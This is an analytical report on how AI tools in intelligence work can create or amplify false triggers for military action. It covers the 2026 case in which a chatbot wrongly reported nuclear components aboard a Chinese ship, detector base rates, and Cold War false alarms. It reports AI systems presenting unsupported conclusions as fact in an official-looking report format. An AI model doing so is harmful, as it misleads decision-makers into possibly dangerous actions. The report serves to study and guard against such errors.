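# Could AI-assisted intelligence analysis create or amplify false triggers for military escalation?

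## How intelligence reports lead to military action

Intelligence is information about foreign forces and governments that specialists collect, check and write up so that commanders and political leaders can decide what to do. Most of it leads to no action, but occasionally a single report leads commanders to move ships or aircraft within hours. A *false trigger* is a mistaken report or alert that prompts, or nearly prompts, a military response. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI at most steps between the sensor and the commander, where it flags unusual activity, translates and summarises intercepted messages, and drafts reports.

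False triggers are errors in what decision-makers hear and read. They lead to military action when a person receives a report, believes it and gives an order. Weapons that choose targets themselves are a separate problem, because an error can lead from the sensor to a strike without a person acting on a report in between. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses one such project, Goalkeeper, a ship-launched drone that the US Navy has tried to adapt for attacking targets.

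### From an intercept to an order

In a hypothetical example, a listening post beside a tense strait records a short radio call from a port officer to the captain of a patrol boat. Static covers the first words, so even a good linguist can make out only the rest: "... the long ones aboard before the tide. We may go out tonight."

That is collection. In the United States, the National Security Agency collects, processes and reports signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications, according to *What is Intelligence?*, an overview from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) manages imagery. Next, during processing, linguists or software clean up the audio, transcribe it, translate it, and attach a time and a place. The result is still *raw reporting*, which is unevaluated material such as an intercept, an image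 or an agent's statement. Nobody has yet asked whether the port officer knows the boats' orders, or what the long ones are.

During analysis, an analyst checks the call against satellite images of the pier, the boats' habits and the navy's exercise calendar. Sailors on this coast have used "long ones" to mean both missiles and fuel hoses. So the analyst writes, with low confidence because the judgement is based on one partly audible call, that the boats may be preparing to sail tonight, possibly with missiles. Once colleagues have reviewed it, this assessment is *finished intelligence*, an evaluated report written for commanders or policymakers.

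A "finished" intelligence report has completed the production process, but that guarantees very little about its quality. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 reports from the previous decade. A presidential advisory board had selected them from hundreds of finished reports, and an internal review agreed that they fell short of the agency's standards for analysis and political independence.

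Agencies disseminate reports through classified networks, briefings and shared displays to people who can act on them. The Pentagon has a centre for this, attached to the Joint Staff, which the Congressional Research Service (2022) describes as a continuous alert centre that uses every type of source to provide early warning and crisis support. The distance from analyst to commander can be short. NGA (2026) told Congress that it has its own staff at all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. In a crisis, raw reporting may also reach a commander before any analyst has finished analysing it.

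The commander can then do nothing, send a drone for a closer look, put a frigate on alert, move the frigate toward the port, or fire first if the rules of engagement allow it. Every option except doing nothing may be visible from the shore, where another navy's analysts are writing their own reports.

### Warning, and two ways of being wrong

Analysts who watch for attacks practise *warning intelligence*, which means telling leaders about a threat early enough for them to respond. A US Department of Defense (DoD) directive requires this warning to be accurate and timely, so that decision-makers keep the widest range of options. These requirements conflict, because waiting for a second intercept makes a report more accurate but leaves leaders less time to act on it.

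*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study from the US National Intelligence University, found little consensus among practitioners even on what warning means. It derived seven principles from the literature and consultations with experts. Two of these principles bear directly on false triggers. Warning analysts focus more on what is possible than on what is probable, whereas ordinary analysis settles on the most likely explanation. They also aim to persuade, because a warning that prompts no decision has failed. Both habits make sense for guarding against surprise attack, but they also mean that an unlikely assessment can properly reach senior officials, provided that analysts' doubts about it are passed on too.

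Much of the work is watching *indicators*, signs that may precede an attack, such as cancelled leave, fuel trucks on the pier, or crews loading missiles. Most indicators have more than one possible meaning; navies also load missiles for exercises, for example.

Analysts express doubt partly through *confidence levels*, which American agencies usually grade as high, moderate or low. The grade describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not the probability of the event, which analysts express in separate terms such as "likely" or "almost certainly". An analyst can judge a sortie likely but have low confidence in that judgement, because one more intercept might overturn it. Hurried readers easily confuse confidence with probability.

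A warning can fail as a *false positive*, which is an alert when the event sought is absent, or as a *missed event*, which is an attack that no alert preceded. Suppose software scores the activity at the patrol-boat base every evening from 0 to 100. Evenings before a real armed sortie have scored between 60 and 95. Ordinary evenings mostly score below 50, but some with exercises or fuel deliveries have scored as high as 80. If the operators set the alarm at 81, no ordinary evening sets it off, but the software misses every sortie that scores between 60 and 80. If they lower it to 60, it catches every sortie but also goes off for the busier exercises and deliveries.

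The two ranges overlap, so no setting eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms, and with the same evidence, reducing one tends to increase the other. Better evidence, such as from a camera that can tell a missile canister from a fuel hose, would reduce the overlap and allow fewer errors of both kinds. Warning staffs understandably prefer the low setting, since a missed attack may lead to the loss of a fleet and a false alarm usually means only a lost night's sleep. But a false alarm can do much more harm if somebody acts on it.

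### Creating, amplifying and hardening

AI could contribute to a false trigger in three ways. The port officer's call can illustrate all three if we assume that the crews were only stowing fuel hoses before a routine exercise.

Software can create a *phantom event*, which is a reported attack, shipment or movement that did not happen. A transcription program that tends to produce complete sentences fills the static with the word "load". A translation program then renders "the long ones" as "missiles". The analyst reads "Load the missiles aboard before the tide", which points to a missile loading that did not happen. Language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it, can also *hallucinate*, meaning that they present as fact a statement their sources do not support. A model's summary of the call might add that the boats intend to meet a foreign frigate,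 though neither man mentioned one. An image detector can create a phantom event without any language model, by labelling a hose as a missile canister.

A program can amplify a weak signal without stating anything false. The listening post records several thousand calls that day, and a ranking program moves one port officer's call to the top of the watch officer's queue because it contains "aboard" and "tonight", which are on the program's list of indicators. The call appears beside a satellite image of a truck on the pier. Both items are genuine, but port officers talk like this most weeks and trucks park there most days. The watch officer does not see those other calls or those other days, so two ordinary facts start to look like a pattern.

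*Hardening* is the loss of doubt about a claim as people or programs summarise, reformat and pass it on without new evidence. Working from one bad recording, the analyst wrote with low confidence that the boats "may be preparing to sail tonight, possibly with missiles". The summary for regional headquarters reads "Patrol boats preparing to sail tonight with missiles". The commander's display has room for only four words, and it reads "Missile boats sailing tonight".

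A check that catches one of these faults can miss another. Anyone who replays the recording will notice that nobody audibly said "load". Replaying it won't reveal amplification, because the recording is accurate. Detecting that requires finding out how often the same words came up on quiet nights. Hardening shows only when someone compares the last version with the first. People introduced all of these faults before computers, but AI changes how many items pass through each step, how fast they pass, and how much of the work a person sees.

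### Where AI is in use in late 2026

Detecting objects in images is the oldest and best documented of the current uses. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects. Manson told Bateman that five people might watch a single feed all day and still miss a good deal, and that the software later began to pick out people whom human screeners had overlooked. So the original purpose of the software was to catch what people missed. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms were poorly suited to snow and tanks, and the American team had them retrained overnight on new satellite images.

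NGA's director told Congress that the agency's analysts now use this type of software, including Maven's, to detect objects automatically and to decide what to examine first (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). She expects the agency's incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, which makes a return to unaided human viewing hard to imagine. Some of the output reaches readers without any human work on it. Her predecessor, Frank Whitworth, told Freedberg (2025) that NGA labels such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) so that commanders and the president know this. The label shows a product's origin but not its error rate. NGA also has a process for accrediting its models, and Whitworth said two had passed, MeriTalk reported in 2025.

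The CIA was using AI to translate and to generate alerts from text and signals before it adopted the current generation of chatbots. A former head of analysis told Fortune (2024) that software would contact analysts outside office hours about a possible development. For secrecy, the message left out what the event was and contained only an instruction to come in and look. An alert like that can amplify a weak signal, but it contains too little to invent details or drop a caveat, as an AI-drafted report can.

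In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analysis platforms. They are meant to flag trends, edit, compare drafts with the agency's standards and help draft key judgements, while leaving the thinking to analysts. That division may be hard to keep when the tools help draft key judgements, which are the short conclusions at the front of a finished report. Words of doubt matter most there, and a busy reader often reads no further. The same tool could also catch a missing "possibly" when it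 compares a draft with the standards.

In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a paper for a NATO research symposium, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) judged summarising and drafting to be the language model abilities most directly usable in military work. They based this on conversations with a Microsoft assistant whose training data ended in 2023. The assistant summarised a mission report well, but it gave different answers to the same questions on different days, which they considered a serious concern for military use. Newer models are far more capable, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

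A newer use of AI is answering questions about classified material. One example is the false report on a Chinese ship that Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, now combines many of these functions. It puts drone video, signals intelligence and approved open sources on a single map, drawing on about 179 data feeds by Manson's estimate. Language models, which included Anthropic's Claude when she spoke in March 2026, speed up the steps after objects have been found, but do not find the objects. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. At the same event, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley,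 said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. That is roughly 340 a day, which gives some idea of how fast people were reading the system's output.

Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Sharing one system spares commanders from reconciling data from several, but one wrong label can reach all of them at once, and there are fewer separate systems on which someone might notice a discrepancy.

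Officials openly favour speed. CIA Director Ratcliffe told an industry audience in June that the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", though he added that good intelligence will always need human judgement (Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). The name of the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy reflects the same preference.

Other countries are also adopting AI for intelligence and military work. Semafor reported that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reported on 30 November that Poland had signed a contract for the Maven Smart System to support military decisions. In China, a private firm claimed that it had followed more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft early in 2026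 by cross-checking ship and flight data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US officials doubt such firms can penetrate stealth communications but are still worried by their rise. If a frigate changes course because of a bad report, someone else's software may therefore treat that movement as a warning indicator.

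## The 2026 report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship, but officials then discovered that the claim about its cargo was a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing four anonymous people familiar with it. The episode fits the definition of a false trigger almost exactly, so it matters which parts of the account are well supported.

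### From a manifest to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's commando forces, and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), that intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch, headquartered in Hawaii. When the analyst asked a chatbot about it, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

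All four sources told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and a third source said that military planes were already in the air.

Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military called the operation off. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the cancellation came before any action on the water and that the ship continued its commercial voyage.

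The report's claim that the ship was carrying nuclear components was false, and that claim was the reason for the operation. But the ship was real, and presumably so were the manifest and the intercepts, so one source's description of the report as "entirely false" is probably too strong if taken literally. An officer who checked the ship's name and position might have found nothing wrong and trusted the report more as a result.

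### What remains unknown

Later coverage adds very little independent evidence, because news agencies, shipping sites and newspapers mostly retold CNN's story. It is also unclear how the four sources got their information. They may have read the report themselves, or all heard about it in the same briefing. The outline of the story is still credible, because it includes a named command, a sequence of steps and a cancelled operation, all of which would have left records that an investigator could check.

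The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official did answer Ornedo, as reported in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026), but neither confirmed nor denied the episode. The official said that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats on any given day and, as a matter of policy, does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

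Within days, three Democratic senators asked for investigations. Their letter cites press reports and refers only to a "potential" hallucination, so it does not confirm the story. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its use of classified intercepts suggests that it ran on a classified network, unless the analyst pasted secret material into a public chatbot. But the two categories overlap. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick". The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January also aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading American models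 at every level of classification, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The model's age and quality probably matter more than who supplied it. The Maritime Executive notes that older and cheaper chatbots produce false results more often, so without knowing the model, nobody can tell whether a current one would have made the same mistake.

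CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying either, so it is hard to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. The chatbot might have found a public article about pumps in enrichment and an intercept in which a freight agent mentions an Iranian customer, then combined them into a report of a nuclear shipment. The individual facts would be correct but unrelated. It might instead have used an intercept about another ship with a similar name. Or the ship might have been carrying rice, and the chatbot might have hallucinated the nuclear components.

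The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination and writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, fits all of these possibilities, which call for different checks. Anyone who opened a manifest that listed rice would see the error. Only someone who knows about nuclear procurement would recognise that forty vacuum pumps prove nothing, and that person might have hesitated too.

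It is also unknown who approved the report for release, or whether anyone other than the analyst had to approve it.

The most important unknown is what prompted the late check. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, then a safeguard worked, though late, and it would probably catch many similar errors. But if the check happened only because one officer had a doubt and telephoned the analyst, the next false report could get through. CNN's account fits both explanations. The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, but it gives no number. Any count would also leave out false reports that nobody recognised as false.

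### How the story changed in the retelling

Within about a day, other outlets had repeated CNN's story with less detail and less doubt. The most serious change was in The Jerusalem Post, which wrote that a special operations analyst found that AI had generated the report. According to CNN, officials discovered this when they looked into the report, which was "put together by a special operations command analyst". The mistake is easy to make, but it credits the analyst who missed the error with catching it, and it suggests that the first check worked when it had failed.

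Others made smaller changes. AFP's story attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, but the summary line The Straits Times added to it attributes the error to the analyst. Ynet credits all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the planes. The summary of Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, turns preparations to board the ship into a claim that the US "nearly attacked" it. This is hardening, because nobody had presented new evidence of a planned attack. Boarding can turn violent, but a boarding party usually aims to search or seize a ship, not destroy it.

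The phrase "almost started a war" is only one anonymous source's opinion. For a war to start, the boarding would have had to go ahead, China would have had to respond with force or some other serious measure, and both governments would have had to fail to find a way to back down.

### A format that readers take for a check

The report's familiar format apparently made the chatbot's flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, as Schuler puts it. A standard intelligence report typically has classification markings, a date, a subject line, a description of the sources and a list of recipients. These features aren't evidence about a ship's cargo, but experienced readers have had good reason to trust them, because a document normally had them only after a trained person had written it and a colleague had reviewed it. A language model can produce the same format in seconds, whether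 or not anyone has checked the content.

This could mislead a careful reader. Suppose that a headquarters receives 100 reports in the standard format each month, and that someone has properly checked 98 of them. An officer who assumes that all of them were checked is wrong about two. Analysts then start putting chatbot answers into the same format, sending another 100 reports a month and checking only half of them. Now 52 of the officer's 200 monthly reports, or about one in four, are unchecked, and they look the same as the rest. Most of the unchecked reports may still be true, so the officer could go on trusting the format for months before a false report caused any trouble.

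Reformatting also removes clues that a chatbot wrote the text. In a chat window, the source is obvious, and the answer may include a hedge or advice to verify the result against the manifest. A standard report may include neither, because such reports are written in short, impersonal statements. The description of sources can also mislead. "Signals intelligence and open sources" would have been an accurate account of what the chatbot used, but a reader would naturally assume that someone in an intercept had mentioned nuclear components. Perhaps nobody had, and the connection existed only in the chatbot's answer. The report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how it described its sources or whether it included caveats.

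Officials learned that the analyst had used AI only when they examined the report closely. A label like the one NGA puts on its machine-generated products would at least have given them a reason to ask about the cargo earlier. Distance may have made matters worse. If the report came through the Pacific branch, as the senators' letter says, it concerned a ship in another command's region. Officers in the Middle East could not ask the analyst in person how certain the finding was, so they would have had to rely more on the document.

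In a similar case, Dimyanoglu had AI agents act as analysts. According to a summary of the experiment, their report was well structured, but the material they had retrieved did not support it. One report cannot show how common this fault is, but it suggests that good structure is a poor guide to whether a report's claims have support.

Using AI to format a finding that someone has already checked still saves time and does no obvious harm.

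### The model's error and the missing check

The false report required both the chatbot's error and the analyst's failure to catch it, so dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. It is more useful to ask which of the two failures an organisation can reliably prevent. Models will still make some errors however good they become, so a process that works only when the chatbot is right will eventually fail.

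The second use of AI, for formatting, was probably not essential. The analyst could have typed up the answer by hand in the same format, and commanders would have read the same claim. But if the analyst had spent an hour writing the report, they might have looked at the manifest again and wondered where the nuclear components came from.

According to The Maritime Executive, companies that adopt AI usually hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. By that standard, the analyst was at fault. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, explains the lapse more than it excuses it. But the analyst should not take all the blame. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. Yet Schuler, citing CNN, writes that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard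 for verifying what AI produces.

Of these principles, traceability matters most here. It is not publicly known whether the chatbot linked its conclusion to a line of the manifest and a particular intercept. If it did, the analyst could have opened both within minutes and seen whether they supported the conclusion. If not, the analyst would have had to redo the whole analysis to check it, and might not have had time in the middle of a war.

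Pressure for speed may have contributed too. When Hegseth announced the January strategy, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Someone in a hurry can see review by a second person as such a barrier, but there is no public evidence that anyone removed a review step in this case.

Commanders sent up planes before anyone had established whether the report was reliable. That decision can be defended, because the ship was presumably moving and the planes could still turn back before an irreversible boarding. Preparing while others check a report makes sense as long as someone is checking it. But according to CNN, officials dug deeper only just before the planned operation, which suggests that the serious check began late.

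A false claim can go further than the one in 2026 did without a chatbot being involved. In 1993 the US government accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks. China denied the accusation and eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found none of the chemicals. Unlike the 2026 claim, the accusation became a public dispute between the two governments. The dispute ended without a shot being fired, so a mistaken boarding in 2026 would not necessarily have led to war. But in 1993 the two governments had weeks to negotiate, and the United States was not fighting a war in the region.

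People can also act on a wrong identification much faster than an intelligence report can circulate. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the American warship USS *Gettysburg* fired on US Navy jets during the campaign against Yemen's Houthi forces and shot one down. The Navy had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship missile. A military lawyer with the carrier strike group noticed a friendly marking on the supposed missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." This was a tactical error that didn't involve an intelligence report, so it can't show how far a bad report would spread. It is relevant because the Houthis had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the preceding months, which would have made it easy to believe that another was coming. Officers at war with Iran may likewise have found it easy to believe in a shipment of nuclear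 components.

AI probably made the biggest difference before there was a report to circulate. Without a chatbot, the analyst would have had to read the manifest, search the intercepts, find out which goods have nuclear uses, and argue the connection in writing. Each step takes time and gives the analyst a chance to notice that the connection is missing. An analyst who did not specialize in nuclear procurement would probably have called someone who did, or made no claim about the cargo. With the chatbot, one question was apparently enough. Ornedo quotes one of CNN's sources as saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." A report in the same format based on a person's mistake might have sent up the same planes, but people working without AI would probably produce fewer such reports, and more slowly.

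## Anomaly detection and warning systems

The analyst behind the report on the Chinese ship chose which ship to ask about, but in much warning work, software selects what people examine. It sorts through more ship tracks, flights, radio traffic and satellite images than any staff could view, and passes on a small share. Many of these programs are *anomaly detectors*, which look for departures from an ordinary pattern and can amplify a harmless event into a false trigger.

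### How a detector decides what is unusual

An anomaly detector needs a record of ordinary activity. For merchant ships, this usually comes from the radio signals that broadcast their identity, position, speed and course. From months of these signals, the software learns which routes, speeds and stopping places are common for each type of ship at each time of day and year. It then scores every new track, with higher scores for less probable ones, and raises an alert when a score exceeds a set threshold.

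A simple detector might track only a ferry's speed. The ferry crosses a strait at 18 knots on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 1.5 knots. If it crosses at 12 knots one night, that is four standard deviations below the average, so the detector raises an alert if its threshold is three. Working systems combine many measurements. For radio traffic, these might include how many messages each station sends per hour and which other stations it calls. For images, some systems use a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures of a place. If the network rebuilds a new picture badly, that picture gets a high anomaly score.

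An anomaly score measures how rare an event is. It offers little help in explaining the event, so someone still has to find out the reason. A ferry moving unusually slowly may have engine trouble, or it may be lowering divers over a cable. A navy that disguises an attack as its usual autumn exercise may get a low score.

Crises and exercises make anomaly detection harder because they change what is normal. In the first week of a crisis, warships leave port, airlines change their routes, merchant captains switch off their transponders and headquarters send more messages. Most of this is precaution, but a detector trained on peacetime data gives it all high anomaly scores, so alerts multiply just when commanders are most ready to believe them. Operators can retrain the software on recent weeks, but then it treats a mobilised army as normal. People make this mistake too. Egypt held repeated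 exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another exercise.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if the event it looks for is rare enough. Suppose software examines 1,000,000 observations, of which 10 are hostile events. It detects 95% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other observations. On average, it produces 9.5 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,010 alerts operators receive are real.

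The general formula uses the base rate *b* (how often the event occurs among all the cases), the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*:

share of alerts that are real = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 10,000 of the million observations were real events, about 91% of the same detector's alerts would be real. A manufacturer that tests its product on data containing many hostile events can therefore report excellent results, even if nearly all of the alerts the buyer gets in actual use are false.

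A second check helps greatly if it is independent, meaning that an input that fools the first detector is no more likely than any other input to fool the second. The table's figures apply when the second check has the same error rates as the first and operators act only when both agree.

| | Real events flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
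| With an independent second check | 9.0 | about 1 | 90% |
| With a second check that half of the false alerts also fool | 9.0 | about 500 | 1.8% |

Adding the independent check means missing about half an event more. The last row shows what happens when the check is not independent. For example, a storm might drive hundreds of fishing boats into a naval anchorage, triggering false alarms in both the radar software and the program that analyzes satellite images.

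*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts the conferences that American duty officers held about possible warnings in the 18 months to the end of June 1980. The officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, which bring in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The senators wrote that the final kind of conference, which includes the president, had never been held. None of these warnings came from an actual attack.

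One of the four senior conferences concerned a rocket body falling out of orbit. Another followed a Soviet training launch of four missiles, one of which had an unusual trajectory. Faults in American computers caused the other two.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike. The strike was a simulation that had got into the live system. Many accounts, including *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. The simulation was part of a computer test, and NORAD was later unable to reproduce the way it reached the live display.

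Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same attack. The same computer supplied all of them, so their agreement did not confirm the attack. But both headquarters also had direct lines from the sensors. In a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, while the radars, which were working normally, detected none and the satellites showed no launches. Officers noticed the contradictions within a minute and firmly rejected the warning in less than six.

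Even so, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Wright says bomber crews went to their planes, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown wrote within two weeks of the incident and could ask the people involved, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

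The failure of a 46-cent chip caused the false missile warning of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

At 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any launches. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens began to show submarine-launched missiles.

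According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different headquarters were seeing different attacks. Only the first clue required a separate sensor, while the other two required people who knew what an attack should look like and who compared their screens.

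The reaction continued for a time even though officers disbelieved the warning. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

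The repairs dealt with how data got from the sensors to the people reading it. NORAD gave its line checks a different format from attack warnings and installed a display of its own outgoing messages, which its staff could not see before. SAC's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. NORAD also built a separate test centre for simulated attacks, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. These repairs were sensible, but *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO testimony from 1985, recorded that false events were still occurring.

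Hart and Goldwater denied that the June incidents had brought nuclear war close, because people had judged the data correctly and starting a bomber's engines is far short of sending it to attack. GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", a weaker claim than saying they nearly caused a war. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had in fact complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm.

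The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that a false alarm during a confrontation, or at the same moment as a real Soviet missile test, might have led to a more serious reaction. Such a coincidence was plausible, since a Soviet training launch between the two computer failures led to a senior conference of its own. Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry, that crews busy tracing stray data might have been slow to recognise a real attack behind it.

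### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

In the American cases, computers introduced the errors after the sensors had worked correctly, whereas the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a satellite error. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight when the warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

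Sunlight had reflected off the tops of clouds, and a program that should have filtered out such reflections did not, according to RFE/RL. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traced the reflection to the positions of the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields near the autumn equinox. The satellite did detect a bright source of infrared light where missiles were based, so in anomaly detection terms the reading was a true anomaly with a harmless cause.

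Petrov judged the alarm false and reported it as such. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar, which relies on a different physical effect, showed nothing unusual, but it could not have detected real missiles until minutes later. The radar therefore confirmed a judgement that Petrov had already made from general knowledge.

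That judgement was reasonable but fallible, because a small first strike against Soviet command bunkers might also have begun with five missiles. The Soviet Union later added a backup satellite in a higher orbit, which viewed the missile fields from a different angle. Sunlight was much less likely to fool both satellites at once, so the second could serve as a roughly independent check.

Checking a warning for errors helps only if it is done before the decision is made. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) notes that launching missiles on warning leaves so little time that the assessment has to be almost automatic, with little or no chance to recognise an error. Most of the AI systems in this report support slower decisions, such as whether to board a ship, where people can often re-examine the evidence if somebody asks them to.

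### RYAN and the duty to report

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began a programme to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB ran the programme, named RYAN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", with Soviet military intelligence. It worked rather like an anomaly detection system, with people doing the monitoring. Moscow sent lists of indicators to its stations abroad, and officers in London had to watch for lit windows and full car parks at government buildings after hours, blood donation drives, and unusual movements by senior officials. A later catalogue, preserved in East German archives, listed 292 indicators.

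Much of the public knowledge of RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that stations had to report alarming signs whether or not their own officers believed them. Such a rule can be defended, because an officer in London cannot know what colleagues in Bonn have seen, and a sign that looks trivial alone might matter in combination. But the rule also removed local knowledge, such as the fact that a building's lights were on for the cleaners. Moscow received the signs without the officers' doubts, so hardening occurred at the first step. According to Gordievsky, the reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more.

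An indicator is useful only if it is more common before attacks than at other times. If each of 292 indicators appears by chance on 5% of ordinary days, about 15 will be present on an average peaceful day. Someone determined to find a threat could write a frightening report from any 15. Software can become similarly biased towards alarm, without an order from Moscow, if its developers penalise missed events heavily and false alerts hardly at all.

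RYAN also had a computer model. An American review, "The Soviet War Scare", describes it as combining about 40,000 weighted items into a single figure for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet specialists thought 60 was enough for safety, and in 1984 the figure was 45. The precision was misleading because neither superpower had ever launched a nuclear first strike against the other, so nobody could test whether a low score made such a strike more likely.

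According to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed this review in February 1990, and the government declassified it in 2015. The board concluded that Soviet fear had probably been genuine and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a hair trigger. Its evidence included Soviet military activity during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83.

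Some of that activity was hard to interpret even then, and unusual quiet was just as ambiguous. Soviet aircraft stopped flying for a week, and Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, later wrote that "the absence of flying could always be explained". Then a photograph showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany, and analysts issued a warning.

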